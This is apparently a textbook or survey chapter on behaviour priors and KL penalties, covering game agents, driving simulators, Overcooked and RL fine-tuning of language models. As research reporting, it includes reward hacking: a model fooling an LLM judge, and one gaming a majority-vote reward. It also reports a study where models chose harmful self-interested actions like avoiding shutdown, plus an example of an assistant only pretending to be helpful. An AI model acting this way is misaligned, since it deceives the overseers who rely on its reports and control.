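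With a well-chosen setting, search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points for players rated about 1100, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. For professional Go players, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. When the prior was too weak, accuracy fell below that of imitation alone in both games. The gains in prediction are small but well outside the margin of error. Search also made the agents much stronger, and they won more than 85% of their games against the networks without it.

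### Search near a human policy

Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, as they do in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and success nearly always requires help from rivals. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's army.

For games like this, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, short for "policy-regularised" search with a KL penalty. On each turn, the Diplomacy version works as follows:

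1. A policy cloned from human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a complete set of orders.
2. In each round of the calculation, every player samples an action from its current policy. A value network estimates what each of a player's alternatives would have earned against the others' choices. Q(a) is the average of these estimates for action a over all rounds so far.
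3. Each player's policy becomes π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + α ln π₀(a)) / (κ + α) ), where κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate.
4. The agent acts on its average policy over all the rounds.

Once κ is negligible, step 3 is the closed-form solution from the first section, except that Q now depends on the other players, whose policies are changing at the same time. With a uniform prior, the method approaches what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose them.

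Jacob and colleagues tested several prior strengths. With α = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With α = 0.001, it beat search without a prior by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two agents trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

In games among a mixed pool of agents, piKL scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a search agent without a prior and 7.9% for the imitator. The difference between the two search agents could be due to chance. Adding search to imitation didn't clearly improve the prediction of human moves, although it did in chess and Go.

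### A population of player types

Using a single value of α assumes that all players follow human habits equally closely. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution. In each round of the calculation, each player draws α from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. The higher the value, the more the player does what people usually do instead of pursuing reward. The agent itself plays with α = 0.0001, so it plays to win while allowing for many kinds of opponents. On the first turn, it uses higher values to make its openings more varied and human-like.

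*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied a similar idea to the cooperative card game Hanabi. It used different values of α to model players of different skill, then trained a partner for them. It always used the original cloned policy as the prior, which kept repeated training from drifting away from human conventions.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used their search during self-play to train an agent, Diplodocus, which learned to value positions assuming that strong but human-like play would follow. They trained two versions, with minimum α values of 0.0001 (Low) and 0.01 (High). For comparison, DORA learned by self-play from scratch, and BRBot learned to beat six copies of the cloned human policy.

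They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The table gives standard errors for the games against people, and the ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Score against other agents | Score against people | Rank |
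|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its weakness here probably came from having to play with humans. An expert who reviewed DORA's games noted that, as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and made no allowance for vindictive opponents.

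Starting from human behaviour was not enough to prevent this. An agent called DNVI began self-play with the cloned policy but had no penalty for leaving it, and as training went on it predicted human moves less and less well, much like DORA. Diplodocus-High, which had a KL penalty, kept predicting human moves accurately while its score rose. The penalty therefore kept play human-like as well as speeding up exploration, which had been its main purpose in AlphaStar.

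### Driving with half an hour of data

Driving also depends on shared conventions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a prior from 30 minutes of recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic scenes recorded by self-driving cars. They then trained simulated drivers by self-play to minimise

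(1 − λ) · (reinforcement learning loss) + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π),

with λ = 0.06. The KL divergence is in the reverse of the usual order, so it mainly penalises dropping human habits. The only reward was 1 for reaching the destination. The simulator removed any vehicle that crashed or left the road.

The researchers approximated driving among people by controlling one vehicle and replaying the recorded paths of the rest. The first three columns of the table cover 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded human paths in the 200 training scenes, and a lower distance is more human-like.

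| | Collisions among copies | Collisions in replayed traffic | Destinations reached in replayed traffic | Distance from human paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% | 1.32 |
| Self-play with prior | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% | 0.54 |

When recorded drivers replaced the agent's copies, the collision rate tripled without the prior. It also rose with the prior, but only to about half that level. The 3% collision rate in the paper's abstract is for agents driving among copies of themselves in the training scenes, so it doesn't measure how they would fare among people.

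Cornelisse and Vinitsky argue that self-play is better than training directly in replayed traffic, but their own results are mixed. With the same kind of prior, agents trained in replayed traffic collided in only 11.4% of the unseen replayed scenes, but they reached fewer destinations (72.7%).

The prior didn't have to be very good. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time, because the researchers had inferred those actions imperfectly from positions and speeds. The trained agents left the road only 2–4% of the time in the training scenes, so reinforcement learning corrected many of the errors.

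### Sixty years of simulated practice

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with a much faster simulator. Their agents practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps in the earlier work. They also lost a point for crashing or leaving the road. The table gives percentage results in replayed traffic. "Clean trips" reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road. SMART is a leading imitation model.

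| Method and human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, none | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART, 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

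This time, self-play without human data led to collisions in only 2.7% of scenes. The reward, simulator and choice of vehicle differ from those in the 2024 study, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the prior's benefit in 2024 seems to have come from substituting for practice and for a penalty on crashing.

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but barely changed the share of clean trips, because the agents drove off the road more often. Ten minutes of data made the overall result worse. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, agents with a prior still had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1–2.8%.

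The prior also seems to have made collisions less severe. The share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the severity figures are inconsistent, because the percentages reported for the agent without a prior imply an average speed change of at least 2.6 metres per second, while the stated average is 2.1.

The prior most clearly changed the agents' driving style. Discounting rewards an agent for arriving early, and the average episode lasted 38 steps without the prior and 64 with it. Agents with the prior also kept longer distances and gave way at junctions. Their average error along the direction of travel, measured against the recorded driver, fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6.

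Designers can also make self-play more human-like without demonstrations. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system that learned naturalistic and cautious driving entirely through self-play. GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions, and its designers had to put into the reward much of what a prior can learn from recordings.

### A near-optimal agent as a prior for people

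The work so far uses a model of people as the prior for a strong agent. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) does the reverse, using a strong agent as the prior for a model of people. Human data are often scarce, and a network that starts with random weights has to learn even the basics of the task from those data. A strong agent has already learned the basics, so it can use the data to learn how people differ from the optimum.

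They tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, start it cooking, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with an object or wait. The method has four steps:

1. Train a near-optimal agent by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from about 10¹³ possible layouts.
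2. Copy its weights into the network that will model people.
3. Train this network by behavioural cloning on games between people, and stop when its loss on held-out games starts to rise.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to cook with the finished model.

The copied weights are a prior in the statistical sense, and no KL penalty keeps the model near them afterwards. A variant of the method freezes every layer except the last, so the data can change only how the network maps its existing features to actions.

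The experiment used a simulated cook in place of people. The researchers fitted its behaviour partly to real human data and set the rest by hand. The cook played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and half of these games served as training data. A model trained on this data from random weights delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens, while the near-optimal agent delivered far more than the simulated cook. The model that started from the near-optimal agent came much closer to the cook's score, and freezing the early layers helped slightly more, especially in difficult kitchens.

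The two cloned models had almost the same prediction loss, though only one of them could cook. The simulated cook waited on about 55% of steps, and the model trained from random weights kept its loss low mainly by predicting waiting. For example, a model that gives waiting a probability of 0.95 when the cook waits, but gives the correct move only 0.05 when the cook acts, would have an average loss of 1.38 nats. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.25 in both cases would have a loss of 1.39 nats, but would be five times as likely to make the correct move when one is needed.

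Training with better models of the cook also produced better partners for it. Agents trained with the improved models scored highest with the simulated cook in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes only narrowly. They tended to stay out of its way, while the self-play agent often forced it to change course. The agent trained with the model that couldn't cook did worse than the self-play agent, so a poor model of people can be less useful than assuming they behave optimally.

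### Are people closer to optimal than to random?

Yang and colleagues assume that human-like agents are closer to optimal than to random, but this depends on how one measures closeness. The simulated cook waited more than half the time, and the near-optimal agent never did. If the near-optimal agent gives waiting a probability of 0.001, its loss in predicting the cook's actions averages 3.8 nats per step from the waiting steps alone. An agent that chooses uniformly among the six actions has a total loss of only 1.8 nats per step, so by this measure the cook is closer to random.

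The assumption is much more plausible in terms of reward, because the cook delivers soup and an agent acting at random almost never would. The near-optimal network already represents where to go and what to pick up, and cloning can teach it to wait. But the network would be a bad prior for a KL penalty, because the penalty would discourage waiting at every step.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested a similar assumption on real people, who steered a marker to a goal on a grid. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 44.6% of their moves. Random guessing among the five possible moves would predict 20%, so these people were closer to optimal than to random. A model cloned from about 136,000 human decisions predicted 79.0%, but Yang and colleagues designed their method for cases with much less data.

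Their test in Overcooked also favours the method. They report that real players differ from self-play agents mainly in speed and hardly at all in strategy. A near-optimal agent may be a much worse starting point where people's strategies differ from the agent's. Yang and colleagues tried two other kinds of simulated cook and got similar preliminary results, but left tests with real people to future work.

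### People who respond to the agent

A cloned model or prior treats human behaviour as fixed, but people adapt to what they see an agent doing. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, each of 400 people had to reach the same type of goal as an agent, without communicating. A person who saw the agent move towards a star could head for a star too. The cloned model's accuracy fell to 73.2% in this setting.

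Yu and colleagues therefore trained an agent with a model of how people infer its goal. The model assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the agent's moves, assuming the agent moves as a person would. The resulting agent did significantly better with real people than one trained with the cloned model alone. The agent trained with the cloned model did significantly better than a self-play agent but, at least on this simple task, no better than one trained with a varied population of simulated partners and no human data.

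### Measuring human-likeness

The studies of chess and Diplomacy count how often an agent's most probable move is the one a person made. This measure is easy to interpret but ignores the rest of the distribution. In Overcooked, a model that always predicted waiting would be right 55% of the time but would never cook anything. Prediction loss accounts for every probability, but as the two models of the cook show, it can also hide a failure to do the task. Comparing rewards reveals that failure, but two agents can earn the same reward in very different ways.

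For driving, Cornelisse and colleagues used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated movements and interactions match the distribution in the recordings. Self-play scored 0.680 without a prior and 0.725 with a prior from 30 minutes of data, and more data did not improve the score further. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with the 30-minute prior, so matching the recordings on average does not guarantee safe driving.

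Replayed traffic is an imperfect substitute for human drivers because recorded drivers can't react to the agent. A replayed car may hit the agent from behind when a real driver would have braked, so the 2026 study counts at-fault collisions separately. It also tested the agents among rule-based drivers that keep a safe gap, but neither study tested its agents on the road with people.

Experts can notice qualities that numerical measures don't capture, but their judgements are less consistent. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing the agents' identities. Each chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the most human-like, but they disagreed on which. One expert rated Diplodocus-Low's strength as "exceptional" and another as "very weak". Each expert had seen different games, and only seven per agent.

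The choice of people matters as much as the choice of measure. The Maia networks needed separate training for players of different ratings because beginners and strong players choose different moves. The participants in the Diplomacy tournament came from mailing lists and a website for enthusiasts, while Yu and colleagues recruited paid online workers. A prior learned from either group might predict the other's behaviour poorly. A driving prior learned from recordings in a country where people keep right would follow the wrong convention for Britain.

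In both driving studies, the prior was trained only on demonstrations from the self-driving cars that recorded the scenes, because the data on their movements were the most accurate. The papers call this human driving, but the cars may have been driving themselves some of the time, and even a person driving a test car may be more careful than other motorists.

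## Pretrained language models as behaviour priors

The driving priors in the last section came from recordings of a single activity, whereas a language model learns from text containing hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) or more. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This is behavioural cloning on a very large scale, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. The pretrained model gives a probability to every possible continuation, so developers can use it as a behaviour prior when they train it further by reinforcement learning.

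Many developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. They then use the fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the prior π₀.

### The penalty on each token

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the answer y. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

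ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = Σₜ [ ln π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln π₀(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ].

The average of this sum over answers sampled from the policy is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which each token receives a penalty of α times its term in the sum and the reward is given once, at the end of the answer.

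If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the prior gave it 0.2, that token adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats. An answer of 1,000 tokens that departs from the prior by an average of only 0.02 nats per token still has a total divergence of 20 nats. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the penalty cancels all of it with α = 0.05 but only 2% of it with α = 0.001.

A single token's term in the KL estimate, ln(π/π₀), is negative when the policy π gives the token a lower probability than the prior π₀ does. Many developers therefore use a different estimate, ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π₀/π. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the prior gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratio terms are 0.69 and −0.41, and the alternative terms are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14 nats, but the alternative terms vary less and are never negative.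 The averages match only if the tokens are sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, therefore reweights the estimate when the tokens come from a slightly older copy of the policy.

Because the penalty accumulates over tokens, it favours changes that affect only a few of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without answer keys, where a model is rewarded if its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. The model can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer, whatever its reasoning. If the prior gives that answer 20% of the time, the change adds only ln 5, or about 1.6, nats of divergence from the prior, even after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Changing the reasoning would usually add far more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded coding models for their own certainty,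 and a penalty with α = 0.005 only slowed their drift into overconfidence.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) first considers reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy always writes that text, even if the reward is perfect. For example, a model rewarded for inoffensive sentences could settle on one and repeat it for ever. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which reward training made text less fluent or less varied.

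With the penalty, the best policy is the tilted prior from the first section, applied to whole answers. Call it π*, and let Z again be the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

E[r] − α · KL(π ‖ π₀) = α ln Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means bringing the policy as close as possible to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior. In this reading, the pretrained model is the prior over texts, the reward provides evidence about which texts are wanted, and the trained model approximates the posterior.

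The Bayesian reading is simplest when the requirement is a strict rule. If a chatbot must never swear, the posterior is the prior with all texts containing swear words removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A developer could sample from this distribution without further training, by resampling whenever an answer contains a swear word. Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this reading as separating the choice of distribution from the later choice of how to approximate it. Either choice can go wrong independently of the other.

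Suppose that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Tilting the prior then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/α). With α = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a problem that the prior solves once in a million attempts would have a success rate of 2%. With α = 0.001, the factor has more than 400 digits, and the ideal policy would solve practically every problem that the prior can solve. It would also keep the prior's correct answers in their original proportions. Its divergence from the prior would be −ln p, where p is the prior's success rate, or 1.6 nats if p is 0.2.

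Real training falls well short of this ideal. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing α and doesn't explain some regularities in training from human feedback, such as the tendency of reward to rise in proportion to the square root of the divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping when the divergence reaches a chosen level.

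### Training without the penalty

The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Those scores are most reliable for text like the answers people compared, which is a reason to keep the language model near the prior. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead check the final answer or run tests, and many have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples.

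The *Olmo 3* (2025) report says that removing the penalty allowed larger changes to the policy without making training unstable. The reason given in *Aryabhata 2* (2026) is that the policy and the prior didn't both fit in the memory of the two available processors. Other developers weaken the penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the best strength varies by subject, and for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work best. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a penalty with α = 0.001 preserved the gains from training, while α = 0.1 lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points.

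Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one condition, a rule checked the answer and its format, and in the other, a separate language model judged the answer against the correct one. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
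|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty hurt the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge but no KL penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and ended up far worse than it began. Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with gradient regularisation, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. It beat the KL penalty in all four conditions, though only the smaller model's results cover more than one training run.

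Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) defend a small penalty in *Scaling Up RL*. They argue that the case for omitting it applies mainly to raw pretrained models, which must change a lot before they write long chains of reasoning. Their own model already wrote such chains because it had been trained on a stronger model's answers. A penalty with α = 0.0001 slowed the loss of randomness in its answers and made training more stable.

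However, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that adding a penalty with α = 0.001 barely changed the share of problems their model solved in one attempt but greatly reduced the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. A penalty meant to preserve the prior's behaviour therefore doesn't reliably preserve its variety.

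*ARMOR* (2026) suggests that this happens because the usual KL penalty, as the first section explained, is small even when a model loses most of its original behaviours, which here include valid ways of solving a problem. If a model drops behaviours that made up 90% of its original probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is 2.3 nats. With α = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

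Some reported benefits of a "KL penalty" have nothing to do with a pretrained prior. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch with sparse rewards collapsed without a penalty, but that penalty was for moving away from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data.

### Staying near the prior unaided

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its prior even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They rewarded success and used no KL penalty. They also trained copies by supervised learning on example solutions, tried dozens of settings for each method, and compared models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly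 unchanged, while supervised learning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers the model already gives, so it tends towards the successful policy closest to the prior. Supervised learning pulls the model towards whatever solutions the dataset contains, however unusual they are for that model.

One test of this used a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose the prior, shown a 4, answers "4" half the time, "2" 20% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Dropping the odd digits and keeping the rest in proportion gives a divergence from the prior of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Always answering "8" is equally correct but gives a divergence of 2.3 nats.

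The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. A single curve relating forgetting to divergence on the digit task fitted both training methods and explained 96% of the variation. In the language-model experiments, a similar curve explained 71%. Here they put the prior first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual penalty. When they gave the supervised learner the correct labels closest to the prior, it forgot even less than the reinforcement learner. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the solution a model reaches than on the algorithm used to reach it.

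These results weaken the case for a penalty meant only to prevent forgetting. But the nearest successful policy may be far from the prior if the task is very different from earlier ones. The experiments also measured retained skills, which are only part of what a prior contributes. If a judge is easy to fool, the nearest policy with a high reward may be one that fools it.

### Resetting the prior

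A fixed prior can hold back a long training run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says training often stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the prior comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method, addresses this by periodically replacing the prior with a recent copy of the policy. It also resets the optimiser, which would otherwise carry information from past updates into new ones.

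Liu and colleagues used the same technique to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters over eight consecutive runs. Simply extending the first run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. After a reset, performance recovered and continued to improve. The final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. The resets also coincided at various points with changes to the data, the reward and the number of attempts per problem, so we can't tell from the overall gains how much the resets contributed.

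Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed prior more directly. They trained models to summarise online posts and used a larger reward model to measure how often the models' summaries were better than human-written ones.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| With resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

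The benefit was less consistent on a broader set of instructions. There, resets slightly beat a fixed prior for the smallest of three models, but did slightly worse for the middle one and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

In theory, training to the optimum i times with a reset after each round is equivalent to dividing α by i, as the section on optimal priors showed for alternating updates. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried smaller values of α with a fixed prior on the summarising task, none worked as well as resetting. They found that late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the policy moved to regions where the reward model was more accurate, and the next round started from there. Resets therefore seem to change the path of training as well as weaken the original prior.

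### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Under the closed-form solution, reinforcement learning can only reweight answers to which the prior gives nonzero probability. In principle this hardly limits a language model, which gives every sequence of tokens some probability. In practice, if a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and training samples 16 attempts, the chance of finding a correct answer to learn from is about 0.16%. Researchers disagree about how far training can extend a model's abilities beyond the problems the prior already solves reasonably often.

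Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

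The original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition. For two of these problems, Yue and colleagues calculated from the original model's probabilities that it would readily have produced the trained model's solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more reliable but doesn't create new reasoning, and that it leaves the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers raised pass@k at every k they tested.

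In mathematics, pass@k can give a model credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the original (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These checks show that the original model can solve some hard problems by sound reasoning, but they cover too few problems to establish which model solves more.

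A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, training improved results at every k up to 1,024. The comparison depends on judging a lot of reasoning accurately, which is hard to do by hand, as the paper acknowledges. And guessing doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program would rarely pass every test by luck.

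*AGPO* (2026) agrees that the range of solvable problems shrinks and attributes this to the way training rewards success. Raising the probability of the correct paths a model samples lowers the probability of all other paths, including correct ones it hasn't tried. AGPO relies more on suppressing wrong paths, and the prior determines how the freed probability is distributed among the rest. This requires the prior to be strong already. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title.

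Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the prior gets each one right 10% of the time. It then finds the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. The model can now find a proof that the prior almost never would, even though the prior could already produce every step. This requires training to reward those steps in problems that the model can already solve.

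The objective doesn't cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, because with a small α the ideal policy described above would keep every correct path and outperform the prior at every k. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, and one network has to handle all the problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the original. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer but reported success rates for single attempts, which can't settle the question.

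### Coverage as a predictor of later success

Whether or not training adds abilities, it will do better from a prior that already produces good answers often enough to find them. Developers usually judge pretraining by how well the model predicts the next token. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this can be misleading and propose the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≥ N,

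where y is an answer drawn from the data distribution π_D. It measures the share of answers that the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so a lower value is better. The coverage parameter in the section on demonstrations depended on the single worst action, whereas this measure tolerates some gaps and says how common they are.

Suppose two models each have a divergence KL(π_D ‖ π₀) of 1 nat. The first gives every answer in the data 37% of its correct probability and assigns the rest to nonsense. The second gives 90% of answers the correct probability but makes each of the remaining 10% about 22,000 times too unlikely. With N = 20, the coverage value is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. A developer who can draw 20 answers and pick the best should prefer the first model, even though the two have the same average divergence.

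Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Low divergence also guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is weak:

Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π₀) / ln(N/e).

With a divergence of 10 nats, guaranteeing a value of 0.1 would take about e¹⁰¹ samples. The divergence of a whole answer also tends to grow with its length, so the guarantee soon becomes useless for long answers.

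A model can have good coverage even when its divergence is bad. Suppose 1% of answers in the data are of a rare type that a small training set misses. Like the robot priors that missed a demonstrator's rare actions, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives this type zero probability, so its divergence is infinite. But it still covers the other 99% of answers. Chen and colleagues show that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage faster than divergence, and that coverage doesn't depend on length in the same way.

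In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than divergence did. Sun and colleagues saw a similar decline in pass@k when they trained robot priors for too long. A developer can't compute the coverage profile directly, because the true probabilities of human text are unknown, but Chen and colleagues offer methods for choosing among saved versions of a model that favour those with good coverage. Their proof concerns best-of-N. They think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage, but say that relationship is less well understood. They also assume that the pretraining text contains good answers to the task.

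### Changing the pretraining text

A developer can also try to improve the prior by changing the text the model learns from. This matters most where later training rewards good and bad behaviour equally. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned from its pretraining text how AI assistants behave, and might play either a sincerely helpful assistant or one that only pretends to be. If both behave identically during later training, they earn the same reward, so the reward provides no signal to correct the wrong choice. In the closed-form solution, equal rewards leave the prior's odds between the two unchanged.

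In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on the ordinary text, and another on a version filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the responsible action in the other's.

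The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions about situations such as designing a successor or avoiding shutdown. Each question offered a responsible action and a harmful one that would help an AI pursue its own aims. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning.

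| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Responsible examples added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model chose responsible actions only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Harmful examples made little difference, and none on the textbook questions. Responsible examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the examples didn't describe. They also worked better than filtering, perhaps because many of them showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on little text about such choices.

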